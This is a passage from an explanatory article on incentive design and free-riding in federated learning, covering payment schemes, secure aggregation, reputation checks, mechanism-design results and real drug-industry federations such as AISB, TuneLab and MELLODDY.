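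Participants still have to trust whoever controls the payments. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose whose updates counted. Covenant AI, which developed the larger model, left Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), it accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network. Covenant AI said he had suspended token payments to its projects. Steeves denied that he could, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

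Another way to check work is to repeat it. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which each participant trains a few layers of a model. A validator secretly picks a participant, reruns part of its training and pays a fixed amount for each completed step. Participants cannot tell when a validator is watching, so they have a reason to work all the time. But they must follow the prescribed method exactly, so someone who finds a better way to train would fail this check, though they could earn more under Gauntlet. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

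Both systems require the validator to read the training text, which it can do because participants supply computing power rather than private data. A validator could not assign a hospital its share of scans or repeat the hospital's training without seeing patients' records.

### Hiding scores and updates

*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of paying clients in tokens. One publishes each client's score out of 100 and pays in proportion to it, but publishing a hospital's score could reveal to its rivals that its data are poor. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a client prove its score is at least 50 without revealing the number. Clients who pass and have put up equal stakes get the same payment.

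Pass-or-fail payment can give a cheat a larger share of the money than payment in proportion to score. Suppose 20 honest clients score 75 each and a cheat with ten false identities scores 50 on each. The cheat gets 25% of the money if pay is proportional to score, but 33% if everyone who passes gets the same amount.

Sendros and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model over 20 rounds, drawing ten of 30 clients for each round. Five of the 30 were free-riders. Two sent zeros, two sent random noise and one resent old updates. The free-riders made up 16.7% of the clients and collected 10.3% of the tokens under proportional pay, but 24.5% under the pass-or-fail rule. In one run, clients that sent noise were the only ones to pass in the last four rounds, so they received all the tokens paid in those rounds. Every run also had at least one round in which no client passed or was paid.

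The fault lies in the score, which measures how closely the direction of a client's update matches the average update. With ten clients in a round, a tenth of that average is the client's own update. Random noise has almost nothing in common with the other nine updates, so its score comes almost entirely from this overlap with itself:

score ≈ 100 × (length of the client's update) / (10 × length of the average update)

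The noise always had a length of about 2.1. In round 2, the average update had a length of 1.73, which gives the noise a score of 12. By round 18, the model had almost finished learning and the average update length had shrunk to 0.31, which gives the noise a score of 68. Honest clients' average score fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five, well below the pass mark.

Publishing the scores does not fix them. In the last five rounds of that run, noise scored 49 on average, so proportional pay would give it about 1.7 times as much as honest work. Proportional pay did better over the whole run because noise scored very little in the early rounds. A simple fix is to compare each update with the average of the other nine, which would reduce the score of random noise to about zero. Sendros and colleagues mention this option but say it would complicate the proofs. They also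 acknowledge that nothing ties a proof to the score the coordinator assigned, so a client could prove a score it made up.

Their coordinator sees every update, so the scheme hides scores from the public but hides nothing from the coordinator. Secure aggregation is much stricter. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a practical version in "Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning" (2017). Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 for one weight. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 4. They send 9.2, −2.5 and −5.6. These add up to 1.1, the same as the original values, but the server cannot work out any hospital's value from what it sent. (Real systems draw the secret numbers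 from such a large range that a masked value gives nothing away.)

If the server sees only the total of the clients' updates, it cannot compare them, test them one at a time or check whether one is a copy of its own model. It can still learn about the clients by watching many rounds. If the model improves less whenever a certain hospital takes part, that hospital's data are probably poor. Balázs Pejó and Gergely Biczók showed in "Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation" (2023) that a server can use this method to rank participants by data quality. The server could base payments on the ranking, but the ranking also reveals some of what the hospitals may have wanted to hide.

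The conflict is hard to avoid, because the payer can infer something about a client's contribution from any payment that varies with it. A federation can limit what the payer learns by paying once for many rounds, so that each payment reveals only an average. Sealed hardware like Google's could also run the tests and release only the amount due.

### Comparing clients' data with one another

If a server pays clients for each record, they may invent records. Yiding Chen, Jerry Zhu and Kirthevasan Kandasamy proposed a check in "Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation" (2023), which studies clients that pool data to estimate an average.

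Suppose several hospitals want to know the average blood pressure in a population, where individual readings have a standard deviation of 10. One hospital promises 100 readings but takes only 10 and invents 90 more around their average. The others together supply 900 genuine readings. The cheating hospital's average will typically differ from the others' average by about 3.2, compared with 1.1 if it had taken all 100 readings. Inventing more readings would not reduce this difference, because the hospital does not know the others' average.

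The server adds noise to the data it sends back to each hospital, and adds more when this gap is larger. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that collecting the recommended amount of data and reporting it honestly is then an equilibrium. The combined cost of estimation errors and data collection is at most twice the lowest possible. Their follow-up with Alex Clinton, "A Cramér–von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing" (2025), compares whole distributions instead of averages, so it does not require data that follow a bell curve. The researchers also tried it on text and images.

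These checks work only if clients submit their data before learning anything about other clients' data. Federated averaging doesn't meet this condition, because the server starts every round by sending out a model that reflects everyone's data. A client could use that model to make fabricated data more plausible. The checks also require the server to see the records, or at least detailed statistics about them. Honesty is the best choice only when the other clients are honest too, because if they all copied the same public dataset, their data would agree perfectly.

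### Honest clients with unusual data

Comparing clients' updates can also penalise the clients whose data would add the most. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals will send unusual updates in every round, however carefully it trains.

Reputation scores combine evidence from many rounds. This averages out errors that affect clients at random, but a client whose data are always unusual will still look suspicious every time. In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) tested a reputation system that checks whether a client's speed matches the computing power it claims and whether its contribution falls within the group's usual range. Clients with low scores earn less, and the server removes those below a threshold.

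In a test with 100 clients, ten of them unreliable, the system removed all ten and no honest ones when every client had similar data. When the clients' data differed, the server had to choose between two kinds of mistake. These are the results for the Adult census records:

| Reputation needed to stay | Honest clients removed, out of 90 | Unreliable clients that stayed, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
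| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 removes 1.1 more unreliable clients and 1.6 more honest ones. Raising it above 0.20 removes more honest clients but no more unreliable ones. The model's accuracy varied between 47% and 63% with no clear pattern, so it does not show which threshold is best.

Madabushi and colleagues also give extra weight in the average to updates that point in unusual directions, so that a few large groups of similar clients do not dominate the model. Their system therefore counts unusual data against a client in one step and in its favour in another. Random noise could also receive extra weight, because it too points in an unusual direction.

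Under the payment formula, false alarms raise the payment needed to keep such a client honest. Suppose a server catches 95% of free-riders and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary hospitals, but flags the children's hospital half the time. A payment of 1.2 times the cost of training would keep an ordinary hospital honest. At that rate, the children's hospital would collect only 0.6 times its cost on average, so it would leave or stop training. Keeping it honest would take 2.2 times its cost.

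Wrongly excluding an honest hospital can do more harm than missing a free-rider. A free-rider that returns something close to the shared model slows training and collects money it has not earned, but barely changes the final model. Excluding a children's hospital removes data that no other member has. The server should therefore set a lenient threshold for harmless-looking updates and be stricter with those that damage the model. In a federation of five hospitals, it can also send an auditor to a flagged hospital to find out whether the scans are invented or the patients are younger.

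## What a federation should aim for: more data, welfare or fairness

Researchers who design contracts for federated learning disagree partly because they have different aims. Kang and colleagues' menus maximise the server's profit, while Karimireddy and colleagues maximise the total amount of data. Tang and Wong aim to maximise the members' total welfare, and others want a fair division of the gains. These aims can conflict. In the two-type menu, the server raised its profit from 62.5 to 66.7 by turning down data worth more than they cost.

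### The price of more data

In the ten-client example, accuracy shaping collects about 121,000 records, compared with the 21,544 that maximise the clients' welfare. Collecting the additional records lowers total utility by 0.995, while the resulting rise in accuracy, from 0.907 to 0.932, adds only 0.249. Total utility is 8.11, the same as if each client had trained alone. Under plain sharing, where clients free-ride, it is 8.53, so the clients as a group are better off than under accuracy shaping.

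This result comes from the aim, since the same threat can also produce the best outcome for the clients. Suppose the server promises the full model to every client that contributes at least 2,154 records, and gives any other client only what it could have trained alone. If the others each contribute 2,154 records, a client gets a utility of 0.885 by doing the same and at most 0.811 by contributing less. All ten clients therefore contribute that amount, and the total is efficient.

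Karimireddy and colleagues argue that collecting the most data benefits the model's end users and will probably do society the most good in the long run, even if free access to existing data is better in the short run.

The defence holds if people outside the federation gain enough from accuracy. In the ten-client example, 121,000 records are better than 21,544 only if each point of accuracy benefits outsiders at least three times as much as it benefits the ten clients combined. This is plausible for driverless cars, because safer software protects pedestrians who pay the manufacturer nothing. It is less plausible for a fraud detector, because the banks that use it keep much of the benefit. The long-run argument, that records can also train later models, depends on benefits that the client does not receive, because a client that expects to reuse its own records already has a reason to collect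 them.

### Giving back what each client contributes

Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, propose payments that achieve what they call reciprocal fairness. Each client's benefit, before it subtracts its own costs, equals its Shapley value, measured here by what its data add to the value of everyone's models. Client i receives

pᵢ = φᵢ − aᵢ

where φᵢ is its Shapley value and aᵢ is what the shared model is worth to it. If the result is negative, the client pays. The payments add up to zero.

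*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* shows that this rule leads clients to contribute too much. Part of each client's reward reflects what its data would add to a smaller federation, where data are scarcer and an extra record is worth more. The study proves that, if costs are linear and nobody's data harm anyone else, an equilibrium cannot maximise welfare when every client contributes something but less than its limit.

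In the ten-client example, each client's contribution m under Shapley payments satisfies

a′(m) + a′(2m) + … + a′(10m) = c

The terms on the left are the values of one additional record in federations of one to ten clients. Each client contributes about 7,360 records, more than three times the efficient amount.

The study compares this rule with the Externality mechanism, which it adapts from work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Clients propose contributions and prices, and no client can influence the prices it faces. In equilibrium, each client gets back the cost of its own data and pays for all the data it uses, at a price equal to what one more record is worth to it. With 21,544 records in the pool, that price is 0.000001 per record for each of the ten clients. Each client therefore pays 0.0215 and gets the same amount back, so no money changes hands. At these prices, every client wants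 exactly 21,544 records.

| Rule | Total records | Accuracy | Utility per client | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sharing | 4,642 | 0.857 | 0.811 for one client, 0.857 for nine | 8.53 |
| Externality mechanism | 21,544 | 0.907 | 0.885 | 8.85 |
| Shapley payments | 73,600 | 0.927 | 0.853 | 8.53 |
| Accuracy shaping | 121,000 | 0.932 | 0.811 | 8.11 |

Shapley payments produce almost the same total utility as plain sharing, but they divide it equally and give everyone a better model.

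Each rule has a practical difficulty. Calculating exact Shapley values means evaluating every possible subset of clients, which *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) calls intractable beyond about 20 clients. The number of subsets grows from 32 for five hospitals to more than a million for 20. The Externality mechanism requires clients to find the right equilibrium. The study's simulations calculate the best outcome directly instead of having clients negotiate, so they do not show that clients would reach it.

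### When clients' data differ

Suppose a specialist hospital can learn from a general hospital's scans, but its own scans don't help the general hospital. Each contributes 4,642 records at the usual cost. The specialist's data add 0.857 if it joins first and 0.027 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.442. It receives a model with an accuracy of 0.884, pays the other hospital 0.442 and has 0.396 left after its data costs. It leaves the federation because it would have 0.811 if it trained alone.

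The study attributes one such failure to the opposite cause, a client that helps others a great deal and gets too little in return. Its own formulas rule this out, because the proof that identical clients gain by joining also covers any client whose records are at least as useful to others as to itself.

Pricing data by their value to each user gives a better result for the two hospitals. The general hospital would collect 7,368 records, and the specialist would contribute none and pay half the cost. Each would then have a utility of 0.839. A client that contributes no data is therefore not always a free-rider in any harmful sense, provided that it pays for what it uses. (The study's version of the mechanism needs at least three clients that benefit from each dataset.)

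The study proves that no client loses by joining under the Externality mechanism if no client's data harm the others and every client contributes an amount between zero and its limit. But the mechanism does not reward clients in proportion to what they give. In an example with three clients, one client found another's records three times as useful as its own. It received 1.39 times its Shapley value, while the client that supplied those records received 0.80 times its own.

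Some data make other clients' models worse, for instance because two hospitals label scans differently. The Externality mechanism charges a client for this harm, so a client whose data do more harm than good is better off training alone. Shapley payments compensate a client for the harm that others' data do to it, so they can keep a mildly harmful client in the federation if it is also being harmed.

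The researchers also trained real models on MNIST with three clients, each holding 400 images spread evenly over the ten digits. When each record cost 0.01, some clients preferred to leave under Shapley payments, even though the theory guarantees that clients with the same data and costs gain by joining. That guarantee may not hold in real training, where accuracy does not follow a smooth formula. The clients were also still adjusting their contributions.

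### When more participants make the model worse

A new participant can also discourage others by lowering the quality of the model they receive. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive the error of a simple linear model trained by K clients:

ε = (dγ²/K²) Σₖ (1/Dₖ) + ((K − 1)/K) σ²

Here Dₖ is the number of records client k has, d is the number of features in each record, γ² measures random noise in the data and σ² measures how much clients differ. A client with few records adds a noisy model to the average, which raises the first term. The second term grows with every client that joins.

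Suppose five clients have 300 records each and their data are alike, so σ² is zero. Adding a sixth client with only 50 records raises the error by 53%. The error peaks with three such small clients, but with ten it is still 44% higher than with the original five alone.

The formula gives every client's model equal weight. If the server weighted the models by number of records, as standard federated averaging does, the sixth client would reduce the error by 3%. Better weighting therefore solves the problem only when clients have similar data.

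Li and colleagues let clients buy the model instead of helping to train it. Their mechanism sets the price and the rewards so that buyers and trainers all gain the same amount, which rises with total welfare. Suppose a model is worth €100 to each of three hospitals, and one of them can train it for €60. The other two pay €20 each, the first receives the €40, and all three gain €80. To set the reward, the platform has to know each type of client's training cost.

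The researchers tested this on 20 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. On MNIST, total welfare was up to 352% higher than the best achievable when only clients that train receive the model. On CIFAR-10, where the clients had different data, the gains were 90% as training costs varied and 110% as the required accuracy varied. Much of the improvement comes from giving the model to clients that would not receive it in the comparison. The devices trained real models, but a formula set the models' value, which rose 17% for a 1% reduction in error.

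### Clients that do better alone

A client that already has a better model loses nothing if the shared one is withheld. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated clients that reject the shared model whenever their own is at least as accurate on their data. With standard averaging, participation on CIFAR-10 stayed below 12%. Clients left because the early shared model was poor, and their absence made the next one worse. Final accuracy was only 16.6% in the setting where clients' data differed most.

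The proposed remedy involves no payments. Each client estimates how the shared model's accuracy on its data would change if its own update had more or less weight. It sends the server these estimates and the lowest accuracy it would accept, and the server looks for weights that satisfy the clients. In the same setting, participation rose to 53% and accuracy to 66.9%. Requiring every client to take part for the first five rounds and then using standard averaging gave 47.7%, so a bad start explains only part of the problem.

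Yashwanth and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to mixing several sets of weights at random. But the server builds the model from the average of those sets, which it could have chosen directly. The mixing probably helps because it adds a safety margin and keeps the weights closer to equal. The method also assumes honest reports, although a client could exaggerate the accuracy it needs in order to pull the model towards its own data.

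In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) apply the participation constraint throughout training instead of only at the end. They simulated 30 clients under an existing payment scheme and added up each client's gains and losses relative to training alone. After 200 rounds, between 79% and 100% of clients had a cumulative loss. The comparison overstates the early losses because it uses a fully trained local model, which a client training alone would not have had in the first rounds.

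Limiting each client's losses from the start backfires. The shared model begins with random weights, so every client has losses at first. When the server reduces contributions to stop these losses, the model stops improving and the losses continue. With tight limits, contributions fell to zero within 20 rounds in 56 of 57 runs.

Meghrazi and colleagues therefore announce a grace period of 100 rounds and count losses only after it ends. When clients' data differed little or moderately, they did at least as well as they would have alone about 94% to 99% of the time. When the data differed greatly, training on CIFAR-10 still collapsed. Letting each client train its own final layer on top of the shared model raised the share of cases in which clients did at least as well as alone from 14% without the contract to 88%, but the shared model's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.4%. Clients still have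 to bear any losses during the grace period.

On MNIST, when clients' data differed greatly, the share reached only 43%. Between 14 and 19 of the 30 clients had almost nothing to gain from the federation because they could already achieve at least 99% accuracy alone, while the shared model achieved 98.5%.

### What to decide before choosing a contract

A designer has to decide whose gains count. If only the members matter, the server should aim for the efficient total. If patients or pedestrians matter too, it should ask for more records, and a government or charity that represents them could reasonably pay for the extra ones.

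The members also have to agree on what is fair. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that several definitions of fairness can be relevant at once. For the three hospitals with a €60 training cost, the total gain is €240 however they divide it:

| Rule | Hospital that trains | Each of the other two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sharing | €40 | €100 |
| Equal gains | €80 | €80 |
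| Shapley payments | €240 | €0 |

Each hospital will prefer the rule that favours it, which is another reason to agree on the rule in advance.

Finally, the designer must decide who belongs in the federation and whether members need to benefit in every round or only by the end. If a client would do better alone even after training has stabilized, a contract cannot make membership worthwhile for it unless someone compensates it. Meghrazi and colleagues suggest that a federation might exclude such clients, but they leave open whether clients would misreport their costs to avoid exclusion.

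## How far the theory fits real federations

Accuracy shaping works only if the server can withhold the model, and contract menus work only if it can pay money. Most of the theorems also assume that clients compare the cost of an extra record with its benefit. Drug companies run several federations because each company holds decades of laboratory measurements that its rivals would like to learn from. The terms of these federations are at least partly public, and they give some idea of how realistic the assumptions are.

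### Who gets the model

Nine drug companies belong to the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, which trains models to predict how drug molecules attach to proteins. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Apheris, which supplies the network's software, describes the rules in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Members choose which projects to join, and only a project's participants receive its model. They own the weights by contract.

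Reuters reported in *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025) that five companies, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda, joined the first project. They started from OpenFold3, an open academic model, and trained it further on more than 20,000 private structures. On 1,056 structures kept out of training, the share of drug molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, according to Apheris' *Insights into the unknown*. The jointly trained model also beat every model trained on only one company's data, so a company that stayed out missed a better model than it could have built alone. Nature, quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, reported that there were no plans to offer the model outside the consortium.

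Eli Lilly has even more control over TuneLab, a set of drug-discovery models it lends to biotech companies. *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that Lilly trained the models on data it values at more than $1 billion. The biotechs train them further on their own measurements. Companies that join through the software firm Revvity Signals run the models on a hosted platform and spend tokens on predictions, under the terms in its *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026). Hosting should make resale harder than in the AISB Network, whose members own the weights. But Goodwin warns that direct access can let a user extract a model's training data or reverse-engineer its design.

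The design of the model can also limit free-riding. A second Apheris network predicts ADMET properties, which describe how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug and whether the drug is toxic. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix* describes a model whose first part all the members train together and whose final part each member trains privately on its own measurements. A company with no measurements can't train the final part, so its model is incomplete. Members could still free-ride by keeping their best data out of the shared training and using them only for their private parts.

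Google could reserve its improved keyboard for phones that take part in training, but it has little reason to, since it wants every user to have a good keyboard.

### Who pays whom

MELLODDY, a federation of ten drug companies, ran from June 2019 to May 2022 with support from a European public-private partnership, the Innovative Medicines Initiative. Under the partnership's rules, set out in EFPIA's *Industries contribution to IMI projects*, public money went mostly to universities, public bodies and small firms. The large companies contributed staff, equipment and data in return for a better model. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, records the plan to sell the technology afterwards to other drug companies as a service.

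In the newer federations, too, money goes to the operator. TuneLab's participants get a year of free software and a starter pack of tokens, and can buy more tokens. Apheris' *Improving ADME Model Performance by Collaborating on Proprietary Data*, an early consortium proposal, included an annual membership fee and promised rewards for high-quality data without setting an amount.

Companies do put a price on data elsewhere. In ordinary deals between two companies, as Goodwin describes them, a drug company pays for access to a model, and permission to train on its data can form part of the price. A contract menu would therefore be feasible for TuneLab, where one company owns the models and could offer more tokens for more data. It is harder to imagine in the AISB Network, where the members would have to agree on what a rival's structures are worth. (Permissionless training runs do pay strangers,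 but for computing power.)

### What the agreements leave to trust

| Federation | Closest of the five answers | Known terms | What the others cannot easily check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's keyboard | None: Google keeps the owner's costs close to zero | Owners can opt out | Whether the typing data are any good |
| MELLODDY | Payment with the model | A standard data format | Which molecules a company left out |
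| AISB Network | Payment with the model, project by project | Participants own the weights, and data must meet a shared specification | Which structures a company left out |
| ADMET Network | Payment with the model, after a quality check | Members own the models jointly | What a company keeps for its private part |
| TuneLab | Payment with the model, above a minimum contribution | 1,000 measurements a year, Lilly's approval and a signed agreement | Whether the measurements are a company's most useful ones |

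TuneLab has the clearest minimum. A company working on small molecules has to supply 1,000 measurements a year, for example five tests on each of 200 molecules, and old data count. An antibody company needs one type of measurement on 125 antibodies. This resembles the threshold rule for the ten identical clients, in which anyone who contributed 2,154 records got the full model. The published terms offer nothing extra for measurements beyond the minimum, so a company with 50,000 in its archive has no reason to supply more. Lilly may not mind, because the programme's stated aim is diversity, which Lilly expects to get from having many participants, and a low minimum attracts more of them.

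The same terms contain nothing on audits, exit or resale, although the agreement each company signs with Lilly may cover them. Exit is difficult in any federation because, as Goodwin points out, data continue to influence a model after the original files are deleted, so a company that leaves cannot take its contribution back. There is also no established answer on who owns the improvements that partners' data bring, so a company can agree to contribute without knowing what share of the result, if any, it will be entitled to.

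The AISB companies largely solved the problem of hidden effort in computing, because a company that skimped would have had trouble hiding it. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each company supplied 16 high-end Nvidia processors for almost a month, or roughly 11,000 processor-hours. A company could enter a training cycle only after it had its computers, software and security approvals in place. Each round lasted until the slowest member finished, so a delay of 24 seconds per round would have added 40 minutes over 100 rounds, and engineers watched for such delays.

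The companies agreed on a format and quality thresholds, but each checked its own records because nobody else could look at them. These checks can catch a badly prepared structure but cannot reveal whether a company left out the structures from its most promising project.

MELLODDY faced a harder version of the same problem. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies treated even the similarity between one partner's molecules and another's as secret, so they could not compare their collections directly.

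FAITE, a newer federation for antibodies and other biological drugs, uses a human intermediary. The law firm Faegre Drinker collected information from the companies about their data and gave them anonymised analyses, according to the firm's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026). This gives the server more information about its clients' types without revealing any of them to a rival, but it still depends on what the companies choose to tell the lawyers.

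### Evidence of free-riding in the field

Almost every figure on free-riding in federated learning comes from clients that researchers programmed to be selfish. Nakamura's detector and Madabushi and colleagues' reputation system were tested against simulated free-riders on standard datasets. These experiments can show whether a defence works, but they don't measure how often real clients cheat. Zhang and colleagues calculated their figure of 137 free-riders out of 200 by solving a set of equations. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* includes a table in which participation drops significantly without incentives, but the table gives no figures and cites no observations.

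The banks' experiments cannot establish how well the theory fits real federations either. Swift (2025), the bank-owned payments network, tested fraud detection with 13 banks and found that the shared model caught twice as many known frauds as models trained at a single institution. But the ten million transactions were artificial, so no bank had secrets to protect or data worth holding back. As of September 2025, tests on real transactions were still only planned.

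In the keyboard training that Daly and colleagues describe, most phones that contributed nothing had never received a task. Apheris' account of the AISB run mentions a memory leak and slow connections, but no company that contributed less than it could. This is weak evidence that the companies were honest, because Apheris could not see the data and has a commercial interest in presenting the run favorably.

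MELLODDY offers the best test of catastrophic free-riding, in which one client supplies all the data. Ten companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds, and all ten got better models, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. This result is consistent with Karimireddy and colleagues' theory, which would predict generous contributions here because the companies had made their measurements years earlier for other reasons and using them cost little extra.

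The shared model's gains were modest, closing about 4% of the gap to a perfect score on one measure and 2% on another. For a company whose own model scored 0.70, closing 4% of the gap means a score of 0.712. The threat of losing such a small improvement would deter few companies, whereas the AISB result, a rise of 18 percentage points, is worth protecting. How well a threat to withhold the model works depends more on the size of this gain than on the wording of the contract.

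Limited overlap between the companies' data is a simpler explanation for MELLODDY's small gains than withheld data. An Apheris writer who led AstraZeneca's part in the project reports, in the article on ADMET models, that the benefits were largest where several companies had run similar tests on related molecules, and that the volume of data mattered less. In its early consortium proposal, Apheris asked for at least 10,000 data points, but in its later article it argues that a network should judge contributions by what they add to the other members' data. That standard is sensible, but much harder to write into a contract than a number of records.

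### File-sharing networks and laboratory games

People did free-ride on a large scale on internet file-sharing networks. Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman measured traffic on one such network, Gnutella, in "Free Riding on Gnutella" (2000). Nearly 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of hosts supplied almost half of all search responses. When Daniel Hughes, Geoff Coulson and James Walkerdine repeated the measurement in 2005, the share of users offering nothing had risen to 85%.

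The file-sharing system BitTorrent discourages free-riding by having each user's software send data preferentially to those who send data back. This helped, but in 2006 Thomas Locher and colleagues built a version of the software that downloaded at good speeds while uploading nothing, partly by exploiting the data that newcomers received without uploading. A federation that occasionally sends everyone a high-quality reference model takes a similar risk.

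Gnutella is a fair guide to a federation of anonymous participants who can come and go, but a poor one to five companies that know one another and have signed a contract. The comparison is imperfect even for phones, because Google's software does the training by default and an owner has to act to stop it. Gnutella users had to choose a folder to share, and some free-riders probably just never did so, without calculating whether sharing was worthwhile.

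Laboratory experiments show more directly how people decide. In a typical public-goods game, four people receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. If everyone does that, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 that full cooperation would bring.

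Real players start out more generous than the selfish prediction but end up much closer to it. In his 1995 survey of the experiments, John Ledyard found that players typically contribute 40% to 60% of the efficient amount at first and less as the game is repeated. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) collected results for 1,042 participants and found that 73% gave nothing in the final round.

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing regardless. Cooperation decays because people in the first group cut back once they notice the second. When Fehr and Gächter let players see individual contributions and pay to punish low contributors, cooperation in stable groups rose instead of falling, and more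 than 80% of players gave everything in the last round.

A small consortium has the stable membership that helped in those games, but its members often can't see each other's contributions as the players could. An AISB company can see that a rival's processors are running but not whether the rival brought its best structures, so a manager willing to match the others' generosity has little evidence of what they gave. Simple disclosures, such as the anonymised summaries that Faegre Drinker prepared for FAITE, might therefore encourage contributions even without a reward.

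There are good reasons to doubt that the percentages apply to real federations. The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and they knew exactly what each token would return. In the ten-client example, an extra record repays 40% of its cost when the pool holds about 8,550 records, and the return keeps falling as the pool grows. A real company does not know how its return will change with the size of the pool. *Federated data collaboration in BioPharma* (2024), by Ellie Dobson and Robin Roehm of Apheris, lists the difficulty of assessing the return in advance among the obstacles to collaboration, and part of MELLODDY's purpose was to find out whether there was a business case.

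Companies might behave more selfishly than the students in public goods experiments, since they employ people to calculate what is in the company's interest. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981 that economics graduate students contributed about 20% of their tokens in one such experiment, compared with 49% for other participants.

### Competition, privacy law and integration costs

Many people who build federations would rank free-riding low among their concerns. MELLODDY's planners blamed the earlier lack of collaboration on the absence of a secure platform, according to researchportal.be's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY (MELLODDY)*. Dobson and Roehm named privacy and slow compliance work as well as the uncertain return. Privacy law affects hospitals most because their records concern patients. Drug companies worry more about trade secrets, and *TechBio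 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that they are often unwilling to share even failed compounds.

The standard theory leaves out competition, which can reduce contributions. Suppose each of the ten clients in the earlier example loses 5 cents whenever a rival gains a euro from a better model. With nine rivals, an extra record is worth only 55% as much to the client that supplies it, and the total under plain sharing falls from 4,642 records to about 3,120. Once the loss passes 11 cents, nobody contributes. The total that would be best for the members also falls by a third, from 21,544 to about 14,460. Competition therefore makes the project less worthwhile to its members, and free-riding still keeps contributions below the best total by the same proportion as before.

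A federation can respond by choosing its members or its task. In *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) sort organisations into groups so that each organisation benefits only if it helps others, and none helps a competitor or a competitor's supporters. The method did well on benchmark datasets, but if applied strictly to ten rival drug companies, it might leave each with nobody to train with. Apheris instead describes its ADMET work as "pre-competitive", meaning rivals can share it without giving up much advantage. By contrast, MELLODDY's project leader, Hugo Ceulemans, said on the project's website that it let the companies collaborate "in their core competitive space".

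Installing the software and getting approval from the security department cost a company about the same whether it brings 1,000 records or 100,000. These fixed integration costs affect who joins, but they give members no reason to contribute less data. They may also deter the crudest free-riders, since few companies would reserve 16 expensive processors for a month just to send fake updates.

The practitioners' list of obstacles does not settle how far the theory fits real federations. Suppliers of secure software hear most about the problems their software solves, and the federations they describe have already screened their members. Privacy rules also make free-riding harder to detect. Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed organisations, software suppliers and researchers, who raised concerns about incentives and trust between participants as well as doubts about model performance.

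The technical risks are falling as the software improves, BioCentury reported in *Federated learning requires more than Big Tech infrastructure* (2026), but it is unclear how many companies will join when their most valuable data would also help the other participants. A company can join and avoid that problem by contributing only its older records. TuneLab accepts historical data, and a partner elsewhere could not know what newer data the company had kept for itself.
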